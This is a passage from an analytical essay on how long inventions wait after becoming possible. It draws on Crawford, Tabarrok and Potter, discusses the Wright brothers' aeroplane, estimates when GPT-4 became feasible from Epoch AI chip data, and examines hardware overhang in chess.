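Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, would start counting the wait later than Potter does. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* (2022), he sets two conditions for starting the count. The science, components, materials and manufacturing methods must make the invention technically possible, and there must be a market for it at a price somebody will pay. Crawford doesn't count a demonstration as an invention, because a machine that breaks down every hour doesn't solve anyone's problem.

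Crawford's favourite example of a false early date is the steam engine. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven spinning ball in the first century, and some people conclude that Rome could have had steam power. In a companion piece, *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force, than Hero's device. He also asks why, if such a simple device could do useful work, the clever people trying hard to build engines in the 1700s settled on much more complicated ones.

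Crawford therefore expects anyone who says that an invention came late to go through every part, material and process and show that none was missing. He had to correct his own work on the bicycle after overlooking a part. He had described its ancestor, a two-wheeled running machine, as wood with iron tyres, both ancient materials. A reader then pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction.

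Crawford also sets a standard for the opposite claim, that an invention could *not* have come earlier. He thinks the best evidence is a strong motive, several serious attempts that fell short, and a new component that made a large and measurable difference. The electronic computer meets this standard. Armies in the Second World War badly wanted fast calculation, and the Harvard Mark I, which used electromagnetic switches, worked but was slow. The ENIAC of 1945 used vacuum tubes and was about 600 times faster at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907.

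That gives a lag of 38 years. But the ENIAC contained more than 17,000 tubes, and Crawford thinks it plausible that early tubes were too unreliable to work in such numbers. If so, the machine became feasible later and the lag was shorter. He doesn't know of any failed attempt with the older tubes that would settle this. The lag could therefore be anything from a few years to nearly four decades, even for one of the best documented inventions of the century.

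Crawford isn't surprised by a wait of a decade or more between a key component and a commercial product, or of two or three decades when the starting point is a scientific discovery. For earlier periods he allows several decades in the 1700s and 1800s, and centuries before that. More than 50 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, and over a decade between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the drug. Both waits seem ordinary to him, because people have to get the idea, find money, free themselves from other work, and then fail several times. He expects shorter waits where there are more researchers, faster communication and a bigger market. He expects longer ones where society disapproves of the work, which matters for policy because a government can make that disapproval official.

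Crawford writes that he can't immediately think of a gap his account fails to explain. He used to wonder why navies had no flag signalling systems until the late 1700s, but the historian Anton Howes showed that sailors needed telescopes aboard to read the flags. One of Crawford's readers replied that an account isn't really falsifiable if it can attribute any delay to social conditions. The reader has a point, but the telescope is a better explanation than "social conditions" because historians can check when ships began to carry telescopes. Cases like this suggest that some of the long lags on Potter's list would shrink if specialists studied them closely.

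Crawford describes invention as a random process whose speed depends on how badly people want a thing and how many are able to look for it. In the simplest version, an invention has the same chance of appearing every year once it becomes possible. If half of all inventions appear within ten years, that chance is about 6.7% a year, and only 3% should still be missing after 50 years. Potter's figure, counting from the straightforward date, is 10%. So one rate doesn't fit the whole list, and a mix of many inventions with a high yearly chance and a minority with a very low one would fit better. We can't learn much about a new technology from an average lag unless we know which group it belongs to.

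### The inventions that came late

Tabarrok calls inventions that arrived long after they became possible "ideas behind their time", unlike ideas such as Leonardo's helicopter, which came before anyone could build them. From Potter's results, he picks out the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning as quite late. He asks whether there is a pattern but doesn't answer.

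Several of these inventions needed little that was new. The first stethoscope was a rolled sheet of paper. Chemists had known how to make ether for about 300 years when surgeons began to use it in the 1840s. An invention can't be delayed for longer than its newest necessary component has existed, so only those made from old materials can be centuries late. Inventions after 1900 probably depended more often on recent components, which would partly explain why their delays look so short.

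Anaesthesia suggests that strong demand does not guarantee a short lag. Every surgeon and patient had a reason to want it, so demand was about as strong as it could be. It seems that few people were looking in the right place, or that few believed there was anything to find. Crawford would add, correctly, that medicine before the nineteenth century also had few researchers and slow communication.

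Tabarrok's older examples are methods, with no physical parts. In a 2010 passage reproduced in Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010), he suggests that Aristotle or one of his students could have thought of the randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. Aristotle's time is probably too early to start counting, because a trial is much more useful when the experimenter can work out how often luck alone would produce the result, and the mathematics of probability dates from the seventeenth century. Even counting from then, the wait was well over 200 years, since famous medical trials with random assignment came only in the 1940s.

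### A list of successes

These lags are all for inventions that somebody eventually made. Potter's Wikipedia timeline includes only inventions whose effect on history was "profound, global, and enduring", and he stopped at 1970 because historians need time to write about more recent work. His list therefore leaves out anything that became possible in 1900 but wasn't made until 1990, and no such list can include inventions that nobody has made yet.

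Even among inventions that were eventually made, historical lists make lags look shorter than they are, because the number of inventions becoming possible each year has grown. Suppose that half of all inventions appear as soon as they are possible, the other half take 50 years, and the number becoming possible each year doubles every 25 years. The late inventions of 1950 became possible in 1900, when only a quarter as many were becoming possible each year as in 1950. A historian looking at 1950 would therefore find four prompt inventions for every late one and conclude that 20% are late, when the true share is half. The real numbers are unknown, but the bias always runs in this direction while the number becoming possible each year is growing.

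The focus on important inventions probably also shortens the lags, because more people look for them. Many people are working on AI too, but Potter's list is only partly comparable. He pointed out in his 2025 article that the list mixes inventions people wanted in advance, such as the miner's safety lamp, with others whose importance became clear only afterwards, such as electrical induction. The lag for the wanted inventions would be a better guide to AI, but Potter thought that sorting the list this way would be very difficult. Anaesthesia suggests that the wanted inventions would include some long waits too.

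### The aeroplane

The aeroplane is the favourite example of supporters of the short-lag claim, and its records are unusually good. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date of its invention depended on one number, the power an engine delivers for its weight. He expected to find that powered flight came soon after engines matched the muscles of birds on this measure. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected engine data from the period, and the first flight did come at about the time engines reached that level. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not which decade it came in. He extends the comparison to AI systems the size of a human brain, though he calls the aeroplane weak evidence for that.

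Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The line for birds comes from a single species. None of this would change the overall trend of engines improving quickly towards 1900. A bigger limitation is that Kokotajlo made his guess more than a century after the Wrights flew. He hadn't yet seen the engine data, but he knew the date of the flight. A forecast made in 1890 on the same basis would have been far more impressive.

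Figures from the time support his point about engines. In September 1901 the engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright 1901), said that 15 years earlier the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower and gas engines much more. By 1901 steam engines weighed 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines between 12½ and 15.

The Wrights' 1903 engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds, according to *1903 Engine*. That is 15 pounds per horsepower, no better than the gas engines Chanute had described two years earlier. At the 1886 figure of 60 pounds per horsepower, an equally powerful engine would have weighed 720 pounds. *The Early History of the Airplane*, by the Wrights, implies that the whole machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, so the heavier engine would have left only about 30 pounds of that total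 for the pilot, wings, propellers and other parts.

These numbers also give some reason to doubt Potter's earliest plausible date, the late 1880s. Tabarrok explains that date by saying that an engine with enough power for its weight existed from around 1880. Chanute, an engineer who had followed the subject closely, thought the lightest engines of about 1886 were still far too heavy. Somebody may have built a lighter one that he didn't count, or the true feasibility date may be in the 1890s. The lag of about 15 years is therefore uncertain by several years.

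#### Power or control?

Wilbur Wright thought the main remaining problem was control, not engines. In the same lecture he divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and he considered the first two largely solved. He mentioned an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself from the ground but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Once somebody had worked out control, he told the engineers, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

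Leonard Hobbs, who had spent his career developing aircraft engines, agrees with Wilbur about the order of the problems. He writes in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971) that the brothers regarded the engine as secondary and put off getting one. Wilbur estimated in 1901 that several builders had already made motors with half the weight per horsepower that the Wrights would need. The brothers later wrote to a number of manufacturers without success, then started work on their own engine shortly before Christmas 1902. It flew within a year. They paid for everything out of a bicycle business that brought in at most $3,000 a year on average.

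The Wrights' rivals had more money and spent more of it on engine power. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 and gave up. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had money from the War Department and over 15 years of research behind him. His engineer, Charles Manly, was trying to build an engine that performed so far above the norm that many people thought it impossible. *What If Bicycles Held the Secret to Human Flight?* (White 2025) recounts that Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River seconds after launch on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. American Heritage also attributes the Wrights' success to their method of control, and credits earlier experimenters with adequate wings and engines.

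The Wrights learned control without an engine. The German experimenter Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides, but Wilbur calculated that these totaled only five hours in the air over five years. He thought this lack of practice was the main reason the problem had gone unsolved for so long. Lilienthal steered by shifting his body, which was too slow for gusts and too weak for large wings. The brothers instead twisted the wings so that the two ends met the wind at different angles, and tried this on kites and gliders from 1900. When the published tables of air pressure proved unreliable, they measured the pressure on nearly 50 wing shapes themselves, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides.

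The length of the lag depends on whether control counts as a prerequisite or as part of the invention. If control was a prerequisite, it was the last to arrive, in about 1902, and the lag was about a year. If working out control was part of the invention, the last prerequisite was the engine, and the lag was perhaps ten years. A supporter of the short-lag claim can always shorten a lag by counting the last missing idea as a prerequisite. To avoid this, Potter's method has to leave the ideas to the imaginary team and count as prerequisites only what the period could supply.

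The Wrights were close to being that team. They had a period workshop, one employed mechanic and no special training, and they took a little over three years to get from their first glider to their first powered flight. This makes Claude's five years look reasonable. It also suggests that much of the lag was a wait for somebody to start in the right way, since the wood, cloth and wire needed for gliders were available long before 1900.

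Kokotajlo could reply that light engines drew people to the problem. Chanute's introduction supports this. He recalled that engineers who had looked into flight earlier soon decided that the lack of a light motor was the great obstacle, and most kept away. The Wrights describe the years from 1885 to 1900, when engines were improving fast, as a period of "unexampled activity" in aeronautics. On this view, a new component shortens the wait for the remaining ideas by making them worth looking for. Kokotajlo adds that more power makes the design problem easier, since an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight could lift a crude machine with a rotor at each end.

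The same records also contain evidence against Kokotajlo's argument. By 1900, work on flight was dying down. Maxim had stopped, Lilienthal and the English glider pilot Percy Pilcher had died in crashes, and Chanute and others had relaxed their efforts. The public had come to regard flying as something like perpetual motion. Better engines had attracted many people to the problem, but most of them had left without solving it. The engine power needed for flight also wasn't fixed, because it depended on the propellers. The Wrights' propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's had. With propellers like their rivals', the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower to do the work of 12. Engines a hundred times better would have made up for almost any lack of skill, but waiting for them could have taken decades. That part of Kokotajlo's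 argument therefore supports the eventual-arrival claim more than the short-lag claim.

The best clue to what would have happened without the Wrights is Alberto Santos-Dumont's flight of 23 October 1906, less than three years after theirs. Today I Found Out's *How Did the Wright Brothers Win the Race Into the Air?* says it is generally considered the first powered aeroplane flight in Europe. The comparison is imperfect because Wilbur had described the brothers' gliders and their twisting wings to an audience of engineers in 1901, so later experimenters didn't have to start from nothing. Still, the flight makes Kokotajlo's modest claim believable. Without the Wrights, the aeroplane would probably have come by about 1910, give or take a few years, and that date would seem just as natural to people today.

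Even the 1903 date for the airplane depends on what counts as an invention. The longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. In 1904 the Wright brothers found that their machine would sometimes tip over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did, and in 1905 it hit a thorn tree during one such turn. The 1903 Flyer meets Potter's standard of a working example, but under Crawford's standard, which requires something people can use, the invention came at least two years later.

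### What ten years means

A few years more or less hardly matter when asking whether aeroplanes were inevitable. Ether anaesthesia came about 300 years after it became possible, and the Wrights' delay was short by comparison. Potter and Crawford both treat a decade's wait as normal, which is right on the scale of centuries.

A decade is a very long time for AI policy. In 2016 nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Most governments face an election every four or five years. People who want to slow AI down are often asking for a few extra years to test systems and write laws. The category "within ten years of the straightforward date" is too broad to show a delay that short.

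Suppose advanced AI behaved like Potter's inventions after 1900, with a constant yearly chance of arrival that brings 75% of them within ten years of the straightforward date. It would then have a 50% chance of arriving within five years of that date and a 25% chance of taking more than ten. Even a government that knew the straightforward date exactly, which none does, would not know whether it had one year to prepare or twelve.

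Potter's figures also can't rule out that policy makes a difference of this size. If a treaty had delayed one of the inventions he studied by eight years, and the inventor had then succeeded at once, the invention would still count as arriving within a decade.

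## When did GPT-4 become possible?

Computing power is easier to count than the insights behind the aeroplane, so AI should be a good test of the short-lag claim. Barnett and colleagues put the lag for GPT-4 at two years because they infer from the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, that enough computing power "only became available around 2020".

They don't show the calculation behind that date or explain what "available" means. It could mean that enough chips existed worldwide, or that one company could have got them at a price it was willing to pay. The choice of meaning affects the answer far more than any error in the revenue figures.

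Anyone can repeat the test, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has published quarterly estimates of the computing power of NVIDIA's chips. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI and Erdil used to work there, so they may well have had similar figures in mind when they wrote the essay.

### From revenue to chips

NVIDIA reports its earnings every quarter but rarely says how many chips of each kind it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue. It starts with NVIDIA's data centre revenue, which excludes gaming cards, and assumes that about 80% comes from AI chips and the rest from networking equipment.

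Epoch next works out which chips the money bought. It keeps a list of known AI clusters (large groups of connected chips) that gives the type and number of chips in each. It multiplies these numbers by the chips' prices, which it assumes fall by 30% a year after launch. The known clusters account for only about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch scales them up to match NVIDIA's revenue, assuming that the unknown clusters contain the same mix of chips. It allows three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Finally, it subtracts chips as they fail, after five years on average, and multiplies the number left by their speed.

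As a simplified example, suppose NVIDIA earns $1 billion from data centres in a quarter, of which $800 million is for chips that sell for $10,000 each. It has then sold 80,000 chips. If each chip can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed of the A100 chips used to train GPT-4, the quarter adds 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second to the world's chip stock. If the real price was $15,000, the quarter adds a third less. This uncertainty is realistic, since Epoch AI's later model of chip sales uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 in 2022 and 2023.

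Estimating chip shipments from revenue seems to work fairly well for recent years. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated about 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

The estimates for the years that matter here are rougher. Epoch's list of clusters aims for broad coverage only from 2019 and includes mainly the largest clusters for earlier years. The figures also move in jumps. The estimated stock of A100-generation chips stays flat for two quarters in 2020 and then grows tenfold in the next. A feasibility date based on these figures could easily be wrong by a quarter or two, and by more if it falls before 2019.

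NVIDIA's revenue also leaves out the AI chips that Google designs for itself, called TPUs. Epoch AI thinks TPUs may provide about as much computing power as NVIDIA's chips. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. We therefore can't use NVIDIA's revenue to work out when Google could have trained a model of GPT-4's size. The world's chip stock was growing 2.3-fold a year, so if TPUs doubled it, a training run that needed a given share of the stock would have been possible about ten months earlier.

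You also can't tell from revenue who owns the chips, where they are, or whether fast cables connect them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so a thousand universities with twenty chips each couldn't have trained GPT-4, even though together they would own as many chips as OpenAI used for it.

### Rebuilding the test

A training run is feasible when

chip stock × share given to the run × utilisation × duration ≥ training compute

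Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips fall short mostly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs, and 35% is a reasonable assumption for GPT-4.

The other two inputs are also estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision, so 2 × 10²⁵ is close enough. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. The middle of that range is 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds. The chips therefore needed a combined top speed of

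2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.35 × 8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

That is the speed of about 22,300 A100s. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) puts the actual number at around 20,000. The two figures are close, but they aren't independent, because Epoch calculated GPT-4's training compute from its hardware and training time.

The remaining unknown is the share of the world's NVIDIA data-centre chips that one training run could use. If a run could use all of them, the stock would have to be 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If it could use a tenth of them, the stock would have to be ten times as large. Adding up Epoch's quarterly figures for all chip types gives the dates below, when the stock reached each size. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August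 2022, so a 95-day run would have begun around May. The last column counts back from May 2022.

| Share of NVIDIA's chip stock | Stock needed (FLOP per second) | First quarter with enough | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | Q2 2018 | 4 years |
| 10% | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | Q2 2020 | 2 years |
| 5% | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Q1 2021 | 15 months |
| 2% | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | Q1 2022 | 3 months |
| 1% | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | Q3 2022 | none |

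The stock had almost reached each of the first two thresholds a quarter earlier, at 6.8 × 10¹⁸ in the first quarter of 2018 and 6.6 × 10¹⁹ in the first quarter of 2020.

The lag is therefore anywhere from zero to four years, depending on what share of all NVIDIA's data-centre chips one developer could have used. Barnett and colleagues never mention this share, but their date of "around 2020" is right if it was between 5% and 10% for three months. OpenAI's actual run needed only about 1.3% of the stock in the second quarter of 2022.

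A developer might conceivably have assembled 5% or 10% of the world's AI computing power in 2020, since a single site can now hold several per cent of it. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the main Hopper chip, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An earlier count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world total at more than 15 million. The total has grown since then, so Colossus 2 must have less than 10% of it. However, its owner built it when the whole industry was spending heavily on AI. In 2020 a developer would have needed four to eight times the share that OpenAI used two years later, for a kind of product that had not yet made much money.

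Using OpenAI's real share of the stock, 1.3%, instead doesn't solve the problem. Under that assumption, the run becomes feasible in the same quarter that OpenAI started it, so the lag is zero whatever the history of the technology had been.

The other inputs shift the dates by much less than the four years between the top and bottom rows of the table. At 50% utilisation, the date for a 10% share moves from the second quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2019, and at 30% it doesn't change. If GPT-4's true training compute was twice Epoch's estimate, every date would be roughly ten months later.

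### The graphics cards of 2012

A year before the essay, two of its authors, Erdil and Besiroglu, published a calculation that suggests a much earlier date. They started from AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose success in 2012 drew many researchers to neural networks. Its creators trained it for five or six days on two NVIDIA gaming cards, GTX 580s. Erdil and Besiroglu asked how large a model somebody could have trained in three months with an unlimited number of these cards.

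Their answer was 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute. Reaching that figure would have taken 16 million cards, or about $5 billion at around $300 each. They estimated that GPT-4's chips cost about $400 million.

The two prices are for runs of different sizes. A run of GPT-4's size, about a fifth of the 2012 run, would have needed 3.2 million cards and cost around $1 billion. Under the assumptions behind the table above, 35% utilisation and 95 days, it would have needed 4.4 million cards and cost $1.3 billion. So the 2012 cards would have cost roughly three times as much as the chips OpenAI used ten years later. If GPT-4 became possible when somebody could have bought enough hardware for about a billion dollars, that was in 2012 and the lag was ten years.

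#### How the simulation works

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes in detail the model of training that the simulator uses. A language model learns from text in batches, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly after each batch. The simulated 2012 developer divides the cards into 1,024 groups, each with a copy of the model, and gives each group a different part of the batch. Within each group, the developer splits the model's layers into 32 stages and divides the arithmetic of each stage among 512 cards, for a total of 16.8 million cards (1,024 × 32 × 512).

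All the groups must combine their results before the next batch can begin, and the cards within a group exchange data much more often. Adding cards leaves each one with less arithmetic to do between exchanges, until they spend much of their time waiting for the network. Larger batches would give them more to do, but beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves what the model learns. The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is the size of the largest run that could keep the cards above 80% of their maximum achievable utilisation.

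#### What it leaves out

The simulator assumes ideal conditions, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess some of the card's properties, including the delays in its calculations and in the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their formula for this kind of limit is accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The 2012 limit is just five times GPT-4's training compute, so the true limit may have been lower than GPT-4 required. A training run above the limit may still be possible, but the cards would be less efficient and the developer would need more of them. For servers with NVIDIA's V100, a Volta-generation data-centre chip on sale by 2018, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 10²⁷ FLOP, or fifty times GPT-4's training compute. We can therefore be more confident that chips were good enough in 2018 than in 2012.

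Broken cards would have been a serious problem, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not include a failure rate in their list of inputs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 268 chip-related failures in 54 days. Epoch AI calculates from this that a chip fails about once in nine years. At that rate, a cluster of 4.4 million cards would have about one failure a minute. Developers usually respond to a failure by restarting from a saved copy of the model, which would not work if the next failure came a minute later. The 2012 developer would have needed a way to keep training while cards were failing.

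The price of $1.3 billion also covers only the cards. The simulation puts eight cards in each machine, so 4.4 million cards would need 550,000 machines. If each machine cost as much as the cards inside it, the total would reach $2.6 billion, excluding the network, buildings and electricity. Building and training such a model in 2012 would also have required knowledge that nobody had then.

The simulation is good evidence that hardware speed didn't rule out a model of GPT-4's size in 2012, given an unlimited budget. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have completed the training run.

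### What a spending limit does to the date

Gaming cards are cheap for their speed partly because they lack the memory and fast connections that large training runs need. Data-centre chips give a more realistic price. Cottier and colleagues list the speeds and prices of four that NVIDIA sold between 2014 and 2020. Dividing the 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second that GPT-4 needed by each chip's speed gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's price gives the total cost.

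| Chip | Year of price | Speed (10¹² FLOP per second) | Price per chip | Chips needed | Total for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 8 | $5,000 | 870,000 | $4.4 billion |
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | $5,699 | 366,000 | $2.1 billion |
| V100 | 2018 | 125 | $11,458 | 56,000 | $640 million |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | $15,000 | 22,000 | $335 million |

This table can be used to find the year the run became affordable under a given spending limit. A developer willing to pay $5 billion for chips could have done the run in 2014. With a limit of $1 billion, the year is 2018, and with $500 million it is 2020.

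The limit also depends on what we count as the cost of a run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, including servers and networking, cost $800 million to buy. But OpenAI needed it for only about three months, and it kept much of its value afterward. Counting only the value it lost during the run, plus electricity, they get $40 million. The lower figure is relevant to a developer who can rent a cluster, although renting usually costs more. It's less relevant to the first run of its size, because somebody has to spend the full $800 million before there is anything to rent.

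#### How fast chips get cheaper

In November 2026 Epoch AI put the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. The underlying analysis, which Epoch AI based on the chips sold each quarter up to the end of 2025, gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. If a run is too expensive today, the time until it fits a fixed spending limit is

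years to wait = ln(cost today ÷ spending limit) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer who can pay half of today's price must wait 1.7 years. One who can pay a tenth must wait 5.8 years, or between 4.5 and 7.5 years across the confidence interval. Suppose the improvement had been 49% a year since 2020, when the chips for a run of GPT-4's size cost about $335 million. A developer who would spend only $33.5 million on chips could then have afforded them in about 2026.

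Prices don't fall this smoothly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar rose roughly 36-fold. Epoch's measure uses manufacturers' advertised top speeds and includes some of the speed gained from calculating with less precise numbers, so the gain for a particular training run could be smaller.

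Computing can also become more expensive, so a training run that a developer can afford this year may be too expensive next year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rental price of an H100 rose by 40% in 2026, when demand for AI services outgrew the supply of chips. Offsetting a rise of that size takes about ten months at the recent rate of improvement. TrendForce relays a Chinese report that a server system with H200 chips, which cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

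Cheaper chips also explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. So most of the increase came from developers' decisions to spend more.

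### Possible, affordable and worth buying

The date GPT-4 became possible depends on whether "possible" means that enough chips existed, that a developer could afford them, or that somebody expected the finished model to justify the cost. Enough chips existed in the world by 2018, and perhaps would have in 2012 if somebody had ordered millions of gaming cards. A developer with $1 billion to spend on chips could have afforded enough in 2018, and one with $500 million could have in 2020. OpenAI expected the model to justify the cost by early 2022 at the latest, but chip data can't show when others could reasonably have expected the same.

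The physical date is less firm than it looks, because the number of chips in the world depends on how many have been ordered. In 2016 all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together were too slow for a run of GPT-4's size. But NVIDIA would surely have welcomed a $2.1 billion order for P100s, and with enough time its suppliers might have filled it. A test based on the existing stock ignores this possibility, while one based on price wrongly assumes that a buyer can get any number of chips at the listed price.

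The date that Barnett and colleagues give best fits when GPT-4 became affordable. Their test supports the claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after a company could first have bought the chips for a few hundred million dollars. Two years is a short wait by the standards of Potter's inventions. But this shows only how soon a company acted once the price had fallen to a level it would accept, which is a narrower claim than that inventions quickly follow whatever makes them possible.

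The result also depends on the model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With the same training duration and utilisation as before, xAI needed chips with a combined speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is about 4% of the stock of NVIDIA chips at the end of 2024, three times the share that GPT-4 took. If a developer can use 10% of the stock, Grok-3 became feasible in early 2024 and the lag was less than a year, compared with two years for GPT-4. If a developer can use only 1%, Grok-3 would not have been feasible until the stock was four times as large as it was at the end of 2024, but xAI had already trained it by then.

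No fixed share can be right for both models, because developers committed a larger share of the world's chips as they came to expect more from AI. They also choose the size of their largest models to suit the hardware they can pay for, so the lag between affording such a model and training it will usually be short, whether or not inventions in general quickly follow their prerequisites. A fairer test would be to estimate when a developer could first have afforded the computing power for a capability that people wanted before anyone could build it, such as reliable translation.

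The cost of repeating GPT-4 is no longer much of an obstacle for the largest companies. Lee calculates that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time OpenAI took to do the original.

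## Were ideas, data or money also holding AI back?

Barnett and colleagues date GPT-4's feasibility from the chips alone. But GPT-4 also needed a network design that used the chips well, a great deal of text to learn from, and a company willing to pay. If any of these came later than the chips, GPT-4 became feasible later than Barnett and colleagues estimate.

### Champion-level chess on a 1994 desktop

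Sometimes the computing power for a capability exists but nobody has the methods to use it. AI researchers call this a *hardware overhang*. Chess is a good place to measure an overhang because programs and people are rated on the same Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead can expect to score about three-quarters of the points.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how much computing power a better program would have needed to do the same. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a much later program, could examine, which imitates a slower computer. Stockfish then played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke used old speed tests to convert the number of positions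 into processor speed, and that speed into a calendar year.

Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's rating of 2,850 when limited to 68 million instructions per second. The 100 MHz Intel 486, released in 1994, could run 70 million. So with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer beat him. Hippke also compared Stockfish 8 with the leading desktop programs of each period. At most, its better methods were worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Its advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, because no program can do much with so little computing power.

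Hippke never ran the program on a real 486, so the result depends on the conversions. The dates could be wrong by up to two years, and Hippke puts the error in compute at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%. Neither error would change the conclusion much. A two-year delay would move the date from 1994 to 1996, still before Deep Blue's victory, and in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) Hippke estimated Stockfish 8's rating on a typical 1997 desktop at about 3,000, well above Kasparov's. Hippke also gave the program more memory than many old machines had, but later found that memory makes very little difference to the program's strength.

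Programs that use neural networks did less well on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3,000 on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much compute to match it. Some networks would not have run on old machines at all. These figures also leave out training, which takes far more compute than playing. A programmer in the 1990s might have been able to run Leela's network but could not have trained it. Language models are more like Leela than Stockfish in this respect.

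Even Stockfish 8 needed computing power to develop. Its programmers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and Hippke found that a useful comparison takes at least 100 games. The desktop computers of 2019 were about 1,400 times as fast as a 486, so a test that took them an hour would have taken a 486 two months. In 1994, a 486 could have run the finished program, but its owner would have had great trouble finding all the improvements in it.

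Hippke also tried the reverse experiment, an old program on a new computer, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so Hippke couldn't tell how much the faster computer had helped it. In a more informative comparison, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only eight times as fast in those eight years, and at that pace a 32-fold gain takes about 13 years. Hippke attributes 50–70% of the improvement in ratings to better methods and the rest to hardware. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in slower chess.

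Large overhangs exist outside chess too. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* relays an estimate for a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. With 2003 algorithms, a 1988 computer could have finished in about 17 hours. That is an extreme case, and Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that gains from algorithms were typically 50–100% as large as those from hardware. VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware* describes a study of 113 families of algorithms, of which 43% had improved at least as fast as computer chips on large problems.

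### Can people find better methods without more compute?

If methods improve independently of hardware, they are a separate prerequisite and may arrive at a different time. But if researchers need large computers to find better methods, or to recognize that they work, more compute will tend to bring better methods too, and compute is the binding constraint.

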